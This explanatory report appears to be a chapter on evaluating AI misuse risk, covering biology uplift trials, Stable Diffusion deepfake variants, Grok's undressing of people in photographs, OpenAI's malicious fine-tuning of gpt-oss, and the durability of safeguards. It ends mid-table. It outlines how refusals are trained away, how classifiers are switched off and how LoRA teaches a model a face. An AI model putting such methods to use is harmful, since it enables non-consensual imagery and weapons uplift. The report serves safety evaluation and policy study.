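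These cases are good evidence that working scientists in restricted countries want American models enough to disguise their location. They also show a limit of ordinary safety testing, which usually examines one company's model at a time. A user whom Claude refuses can ask another company's model the same question, so even a perfect refusal rate for Claude would not show how much help that user eventually gets.

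The cases are much weaker evidence of uplift. Nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude, and Anthropic's estimates are its own staff's judgement. The company could see the conversations but not what happened in the laboratories. It does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and says the cases do not show that a Claude-assisted biological threat is imminent. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

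Nobody can calculate from these five cases how common such use is, because Anthropic selected them as notable and cannot count what it failed to detect. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the same week, Google reported that someone had asked Gemini for complete instructions for making a biological weapon, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Such a request is easier to classify, but Anthropic suggests that people who state their purpose so openly are often less sophisticated.

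### Overstated danger or outdated trials

On one reading of this evidence, benchmarks overstate the danger. Models that outscored expert virologists did not help novices finish the laboratory sequence more often, and even strong models make serious mistakes in practical work. In Anthropic's virology trial, participants scored an average of 0.27 without a model and up to 0.68 with Mythos Preview, but those with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, according to the summary of its evaluations.

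AI agents are particularly weak at choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to decide on the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. These criteria reflect what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. Unlike an expert, a novice probably could not supply such a hint.

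The trials may instead be out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those the participants had used. If wrong advice was one of the main obstacles, newer models have reduced that obstacle. No published trial appears to have tested whether novices succeed more often with these newer models.

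The trials also provide little evidence about people who already have training. Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with only basic technical backgrounds, so its assessments now concentrate on experts, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if used without safeguards. All five cases it disclosed involved working scientists, and results from undergraduates are a poor guide to how much a model would help them. The novice trials also do not cover a model fine-tuned for biology, the worst case that OpenAI tried to measure with gpt-oss.

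The laboratory trial is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could quickly turn novices into competent virologists. For decisions about current models, the argument that trials lag behind matters more, because the models' advice has improved and the trial could not rule out a substantial effect even from the older ones. Companies have had to act without a clear answer. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out significant help to amateurs, although it had not demonstrated any. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified.

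Ho and Berg suggested repeating laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, but the results would still lag behind new models. Active Site published its results about six months after the last session of its trial, and two months later SecureBio was already testing GPT-5.5.

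## Image generators and the variants others built from them

Biological trials try to estimate a danger in advance, but image generators have been in wide public use since 2022, so researchers can study the harm they have caused and ask what a test before release could have shown. Much of that harm consists of sexual images of real people, most of them women and girls, made without their consent.

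### The release of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich led the work, with help from the start-up Stability AI, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI gave the model to just over a thousand researchers in August 2022. It published the weights for everyone on 22 August, and the model could run on most modern home computers, as Open Future notes in *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

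Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, list Stable Diffusion's protections: a licence, a user agreement, a trial with early users and a classifier that blocked sexual images. They found no public report of red-teaming for sexual images of real people. The model was trained on a loosely filtered collection of internet images that contained pornography and, as a researcher later showed, images of child sexual abuse. The classifier was a separate part of the software, so anyone who had downloaded the model could switch the classifier off. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI told users they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally.

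OpenAI had released a comparable generator, DALL-E 2, four months earlier, but did not release the weights. It removed sexual images from the training data, blocked the names of celebrities, checked the outputs and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got around these safeguards to generate some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make such images of particular people.

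### How a model learns a new face

An image generator can draw a recognisable likeness only of people who appear in its training images. To draw anyone else, it needs further training on pictures of that person. Retraining the whole model is expensive, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method published in 2021 for language models, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on.

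Many of a model's weights form large tables. Changing every number in a table W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns means adjusting a million numbers. LoRA instead learns two thin tables, B with 1,000 rows and perhaps 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns, and adds their product BA to W. Together B and A hold only 16,000 numbers, so the add-on is a small file that people can share separately and use with any copy of the same model.

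Most add-ons teach a model something unrelated to real people, such as a drawing style or a fictional character. But online guides say that about 20 pictures are enough to teach a model to depict a new person, and one says it takes 15 minutes on a good home computer. A model changed in this way is a derivative, or variant, of the original.

### The count of deepfake variants

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the publicly shared variants for making deepfakes, by which they mean realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. They started with Civitai, a website where users exchange image models, and collected every variant tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were LoRA add-ons. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened.

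Some of the people depicted were not well known. More than 1,000 variants also had an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one variant, and one uploader had shared 975.

The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of these depicted women. The share made for deepfakes was 7% for Stable Diffusion and 29% for Flux. Later papers sometimes apply the 96% to all 34,439 variants, but most of those had no gender tag. Among the variants with a gender tag, "female" outnumbered "male" by 6,883 to 99.

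Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many variants produced convincing or sexual results. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy", and very few had more explicit tags. But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags out. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many images were made, since one person may never open the file and another may make thousands of images with it.

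### After Civitai's ban

At the time of the count, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, it banned models of real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite several removal requests.

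Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947, which they call a lower bound. Only 935 were for likenesses of real people, but this figure is not comparable with the 34,439 found by Hawkins and colleagues, who collected everything under one tag. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords such as "nudify", which would miss many variants named only after a person. More than a third of the models they found infringed intellectual property, for instance by copying cartoon characters, so their total is not a count of sexual deepfakes.

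Of the 8,318 models they found through one archive site, 997 had been removed from Civitai but were still available. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study of the forum 4chan, collected links to 1,451 sexually explicit models, 864 of them for a specific person. Nearly all the links led to an archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original site at least once. People who visit such a forum may be looking for models that have disappeared elsewhere, so deleted models probably make up a smaller share of archived models overall.

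Nobody has shown whether Civitai's ban reduced abuse. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025. Some users may have moved there, although the rise came two months after the ban. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles help even when determined people can get around them, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite piracy research in which removing illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

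### What a test in 2022 could have shown

If a tester had asked Stable Diffusion for a picture of a particular student in August 2022, it would have generated a picture of a stranger, and the tester could have correctly reported that the model could not produce her likeness. The danger to her came from an add-on that someone could make later, a website that did not yet exist, and people who wanted pictures of her.

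Some of those people paid for models or images. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 Civitai requests that offered a reward for one. They identified 323 as requests for deepfakes, including 289 of women. Rewards on the site averaged only about $5 to $6. No test of the weights could have predicted this market or the 14.9 million downloads. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that evaluating an original language model likewise reveals little about its derivatives.

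The kind of harm was easier to foresee than its scale. On 18 August 2022, four days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) warned that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. ActuIA reported that copies had leaked by then and that 4chan users were making nude images with them. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, was already a year old, and within weeks of the release another method, DreamBooth, could teach a model a new person from three to five pictures. Stability AI also wanted others to change the model. In testimony to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) said that open releases let developers "freely use, integrate, or adapt the underlying model".

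A developer could have tested how easily the model can be trained to depict a new person. It could have trained add-ons on different numbers of photographs of consenting volunteers, asked people who know the volunteers whether they recognised them in the generated images, and recorded the cost. It could then have compared the results with those for older models. OpenAI later applied the same idea to its language model gpt-oss, modifying it before release to see what others could do with it.

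Such a test would almost certainly have shown that Stable Diffusion could learn a face with few resources. But Stability AI might have counted that as a success, since the same ability lets people make portraits of themselves or advertisements for their own products. The result is alarming only if the model can also draw convincing nudity, so a tester would need to check both abilities together. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that a test for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has to establish that the person is still recognisable, because explicit images can also be consensual or show nobody real.

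The risk of deepfake variants was already clear when Flux came out in August 2024. Civitai had hosted them for almost two years, and uploads rose sharply that month. Yet developers still seem to rarely test their models after harmful fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports on ten popular open-weight video generators and found none that mentioned such a test.

### Filtering the training data

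Another precaution was to remove sexual images before training, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later found 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 on Civitai, 186 of version 2 and 19,015 of SDXL, a 2023 successor that they believe Stability AI again trained on sexual content.

This is a 200-fold difference, but version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. Based on the ratios that Kamachee and colleagues give, version 1 had about 76,000 non-sexual variants and version 2 only about 900, roughly 80 times fewer. Relative to non-sexual variants, sexual ones were therefore about 2.5 times less common for version 2 than for version 1. The filter may itself explain some of the unpopularity, since some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not produce nudity. But users also complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating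 artists' styles, and its design had changed in other ways.

Users who disliked version 2 could go back to version 1, which was still on their computers. Filtering the training data would have had more effect on the first release than on the second. Filtering also has to be thorough. Alibaba reported filtering the training data for its Wan 2.1 video model but gave almost no details, and Wan models are now among the most popular for making sexual videos.

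Even after thorough filtering, someone can fine-tune a model on sexual images, but they have to teach it about bodies as well as a face. This takes more data and skill, at least until someone shares an add-on that does it. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) suggest that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Generating nudity is probably closer to the simple end.

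### Counting harm after release

Once others can change a model, its developer has to look for harm in places it does not control. Researchers can count published variants and their downloads, but not the add-ons that people make at home and never upload. This probably biases the counts towards famous people, because a model of an actress has an audience on Civitai, while a boy who makes one of a classmate has little reason to publish it.

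Requests reveal more about what people want. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an experiment with Hugging Face Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. It had set up Spaces that appeared to offer image editing but only recorded the requests. They received 1,081 requests within a week, 73% of them sexual, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone, and 6.7% involved a minor. These percentages describe visitors to free, unmoderated pages, which people who use image models for ordinary work may seldom visit.

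Reports to the authorities measure harm more directly, but they do not show which model was used. The American clearing house for reports of child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These cover both hosted and open models, and include offences other than generating images, such as using AI to write grooming guides. Part of the rise may be due to companies searching more thoroughly.

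Incident databases depend on the press, so a rise in recorded incidents may reflect more journalism as well as more abuse. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) records AI Forensics' findings as one entry, although they concerned hundreds of requests. Bengio and colleagues conclude that these harms are well documented but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

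### The same harm from a hosted service

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. One researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026. Users needed only a photograph, not Grok's weights, an add-on or a powerful computer. A hosted service with poor safeguards can therefore cause this harm on a large scale by itself.

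The table sets Grok beside the earlier generators. The entries measure different things in different years, so they show only a rough pattern.

| | Sexual content filtered | Weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | DALL-E 2: no known large-scale abuse of this kind | Grok: 7,751 sexualised images in one hour |
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 2: 186 sexual variants on Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1: 37,075 sexual variants on Civitai |

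Weak protection did damage in both cases, but open release made the damage harder to undo. X restricted some of Grok's image editing after the outcry, and a restriction on a hosted service applies to every user at once. Nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded. Regulators also knew whom to pursue over Grok. By February 2026, French prosecutors had raided X's offices, British regulators had opened investigations and 37 American attorneys general had taken action, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

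Hugging Face's Spaces combine the two arrangements, because the models are open but run on the company's website, where it could block requests. AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces, and seven undressed an AI-generated woman on request. A letter to Hugging Face from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress cites AI Forensics' review of nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3% showed signs of checking outputs, and none checked requests. Most of this abuse is therefore a failure in how the models are hosted, even though they are open.

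A company that hosts an image generator can also keep records of its use, but these help only if the company acts on them. WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photograph of her. According to the complaint, Grok's maker sent the authorities a single report, without the images, and did not hand over the stepfather's IP address despite repeated requests. The suit also names Stability AI, which would have no records to report if someone ran Stable Diffusion at home.

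## gpt-oss: testing the most dangerous version others could make

Before publishing the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Its researchers trained copies of the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to do better at biology and hacking, then compared these copies with models already available. The results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

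### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers of earlier open-weight language models estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal rates describe only the published version, because an attacker can train the refusals away. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a copy that OpenAI trained not to refuse scored over 60%.

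A test of the released model therefore gives only a lower bound on what people can get it to do, since further training, better tools or more attempts may get more out of it. If the test missed something, OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss as it had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading the larger of the two gpt-oss versions more than 3 million times a month.

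### The assumed attacker

In malicious fine-tuning, a developer fine-tunes its own model before release to find out how dangerous others could make it. The developer has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

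That budget is generous, since an attacker at the upper end of the range could have paid for the computing used to train the larger gpt-oss model, though not necessarily for the experiments and expertise that made the training work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that training at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

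The researchers first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to answer requests it would normally refuse. Afterward it refused almost no unsafe prompts, and its scores on general benchmarks did not fall. They then trained one copy further in biology, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They published only an outline of the training and kept the altered copies private.

Biology and cybersecurity are two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework. The researchers left out the third, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the danger threshold there, which OpenAI calls "High", and they expected fine-tuning to add little. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

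For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune the three open-weight models. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking o3.

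### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four written biology tests of its own. One has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up from colleagues or practice. Another contains the long questions about biological threats. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not online.

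The percentage scores in the table come from a summary website, which transcribed them from the charts in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The table also includes OpenAI's expert baselines. The best open rival differs from test to test.

| | Tacit knowledge | Long threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
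| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| With extra biology training as well | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Best open rival, unmodified | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 63 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The extra biology training, which takes the most skill, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. Either no biology training could have improved gpt-oss much more, or this training was not good enough.

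Even after all this, gpt-oss was well behind o3 at finding mistakes in laboratory work, and both fell short of the experts. The two models were so close on tacit knowledge that the difference hardly matters. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss came out one point ahead, but the transcribed scores and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) both put it 1.2 points behind.

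gpt-oss had its largest lead over the other open models on TroubleshootingBench. Even the released version scored significantly higher than they did, and the fully trained copy beat the best of them by 7.3 points. On the long threat questions, two of the unmodified open models scored higher than the fully trained copy, though the differences were within the margin of error.

SecureBio helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned copies did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But on 101 text-only virology questions, the fully trained copy scored 36.4%, while the copy with only its refusals removed scored 42.2%. With so few questions, the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, an attacker interested in virology would use the less heavily trained copy.

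### Results in hacking

The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, many at high-school or college level, and tested it on professional ones. They counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, no model succeeded without help.

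The methods that had worked in biology helped little with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned copy didn't use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early.

An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α) to the share of professional challenges solved after k attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An α below 1 means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each one adds less than the last. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but probably not for someone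 trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### The argument for release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The second conclusion is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose.

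The argument for releasing gpt-oss is that the fine-tuned copies are about as dangerous as anyone could make it. These copies are no more capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and only a little more capable than open models that attackers can already download, so the release would add little risk.

This reasoning has considerable merit. If attackers already have an equally useful model, withholding another prevents little harm and gives up real benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these, including independent scrutiny, safety research that needs access to the weights, and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own computers. The comparison also probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because its rivals had neither fine-tuning nor a browser in OpenAI's own biology tests. With the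 same treatment, they would probably have scored higher.

The comparison with o3 is less convincing because OpenAI could watch how people used o3, ban accounts and add filters, but it can do none of this with copies of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues argue that the same dual-use capability is more likely to be misused in an open-weight model, so developers should set stricter capability limits for such models.

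Two open models with equal scores can also pose different risks, because the one that needs less hardware can reach more people. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for ease of use.

OpenAI's attempt may also fall short of what others later achieve, in which case its result is only a higher lower bound. The researchers say their training data was fairly small and had gaps, their agents had only basic tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous text they had filtered out before training. Although they used some of the best training methods in the industry, which few attackers could match in 2025, the weights will stay available while methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

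Nobody appears to have published results from training a more dangerous version of gpt-oss and measuring it on the same tests. This is only mildly reassuring, since someone who did it to cause harm would have no reason to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not prove that open-weight models are safe, because their abilities are growing quickly.

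### Small increases that add up

Marginal risk depends on what else is available on the day of release. When SecureBio tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model it could use for comparison, and gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI added them to its own tests. Including them cut the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead over the best other open model on tacit knowledge from 7 points to about 1. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen because other companies had released their models first.

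If every company reasons this way, open models can become unacceptably dangerous in small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model scoring 50 on some test would be unacceptable and that the best one available scores 35. A company releases a model that scores 38 and says, correctly, that it adds only three points. A competitor then compares its own model with that one and releases it with a score of 41. After five such releases, the best open model scores 50, although each release added only three points.

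Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario in their first report, published in January 2025. They concluded that companies or regulators need a stable limit on total risk before they can use marginal risk sensibly. They also noted that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about a series of releases, and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

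The closed model in the comparison also goes out of date. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that held for biology, open models would have reached ChatGPT Agent's level between January and July 2026. Once one company has released such a model, every other company can say that its own adds little to what is already available.

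### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. They saw a draft of the study, details of the training data and early results from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

In its own account, METR (2025) reported that it had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Much of the case that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High seemed to depend on this one test.

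OpenAI reran ProtocolQA in a corrected version because an earlier one had overestimated the models' performance. It added training data on finding mistakes in procedures and reported separately how often a model failed because it refused. It also used TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below the experts, so the judgement no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone. It declined a request to run every test with software that generates several answers and picks the best, because it expected little benefit.

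OpenAI only partly followed the recommendation to state clearly what would make a model High. It first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these thresholds stay fixed from one release to the next, which matters for the problem of accumulation.

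The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or well-meaning companies that might help attackers. A biology start-up, for example, could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publish the retrained model. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final study.

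### Whether safeguards survive modification

A developer worried about malicious fine-tuning can try to build safeguards that survive it. Filters around the model don't help, since anyone running it can leave them out. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a safety reminder in the prompt cut gpt-oss-120b's measured rate of hazardous output on biosecurity requests by about 41 percentage points, to 2.5%. The reminder is useful to a company building a legitimate product on the model, but an attacker won't include it.

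Refusals are part of the model itself, but OpenAI's experiment showed that they are not much harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of language models with the safeguards trained away. A company may also weaken safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose.

A safeguard's durability is hard to measure because it depends on the attack. Researchers often count how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. But that number depends on the training data, the size of each adjustment and the attacker's skill. A safeguard that survives one attack may fail immediately against another that nobody tried. Tests of safeguards, like tests of dangerous capabilities, show only what the testers managed to do.

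The questions used to check whether dangerous knowledge has come back can also be misleading. WMDP-Bio, a popular test, has four answers to each question, so guessing should get 25% right. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. Fine-tuning could teach a model such tricks and make it seem to have recovered knowledge it lacks. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question itself, and used a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options together.

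### Filtering hazardous text before training

Developers add most safeguards after a model has learned dangerous material, and further training can bring that knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning it at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

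A program first searched each document for words on a list. The simpler version of the filter dropped any document with at least two of these words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the more selective version, during the last stage of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on general benchmarks. On the version of the test without visible answer options, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

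The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). That was more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject.

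O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and running it longer would cost very little. They think good training data would be the greater obstacle, and note that WMDP and its training texts cost over $200,000 to make. That expense might stop an amateur, but OpenAI assumes an attacker with several times as much to spend on computing alone.

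OpenAI had filtered the data for gpt-oss too, roughly halving the amount of some biological material. Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on general benchmarks, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the reduction had worked, but it did not. Casper and colleagues take the two studies as a sign that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that developers seldom say how much they removed.

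The studies are also less contradictory than they look. Halving the amount of text on a subject still leaves a large model plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. Their comparison isolates the effect of filtering better, because their models differed mainly in the filtering, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways too. But their models were small and not trained for conversation, so the same filter might not work as well on a model the size of gpt-oss.

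Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant summary came with the question, because they could still read and reason about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

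A web browser can supply such text automatically, and in OpenAI's tests it raised gpt-oss's tacit knowledge score from 67.0% to 75.4%. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person usually can too, so the model may add little. Their argument is more persuasive for a single fact than for a long procedure, where the model could also help the person understand the information and work out what went wrong.

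## What developers test before publishing model weights

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before release to find out what others could turn it into, but most developers of open-weight models appear not to adapt their tests to open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published in May 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. The review proposes four evaluation approaches meant to match the particular risks of open weights. Only one family was evaluated using all four, and most were evaluated using none.

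According to Paskov and colleagues, developers still rely largely on practices designed for closed models, which stay under the company's control after release. Stephen Casper had already called for tampering evaluations, which include malicious fine-tuning. He and his colleagues consider these tests necessary for judging the risks of modified versions that other people make.

A model far behind the best ones already available may add little risk even if nobody has tested it well, so the low count does not mean that 36 families of models were dangerous. But outsiders then have to trust the developer that the added risk is small, or test the model themselves.

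### How Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling

Two developers that released open-weight models after the period the review covered described more thorough preparations. One was Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, a language model that also accepts images and sound.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do.

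The company's own evaluations had three parts. The first tested what the model knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, both in direct requests for harmful content and in tasks where the model could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything alarming would do well.

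The outside testers each had early access to the model and studied a different subject. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness. Some of the red-teaming used long, open-ended conversations because a model may start to confirm someone's delusion only after many messages.

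Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores on two public sets of harmful requests, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS also has a set of harmless requests. The table shows a selection of the models, and a higher percentage is better in every column.

| | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
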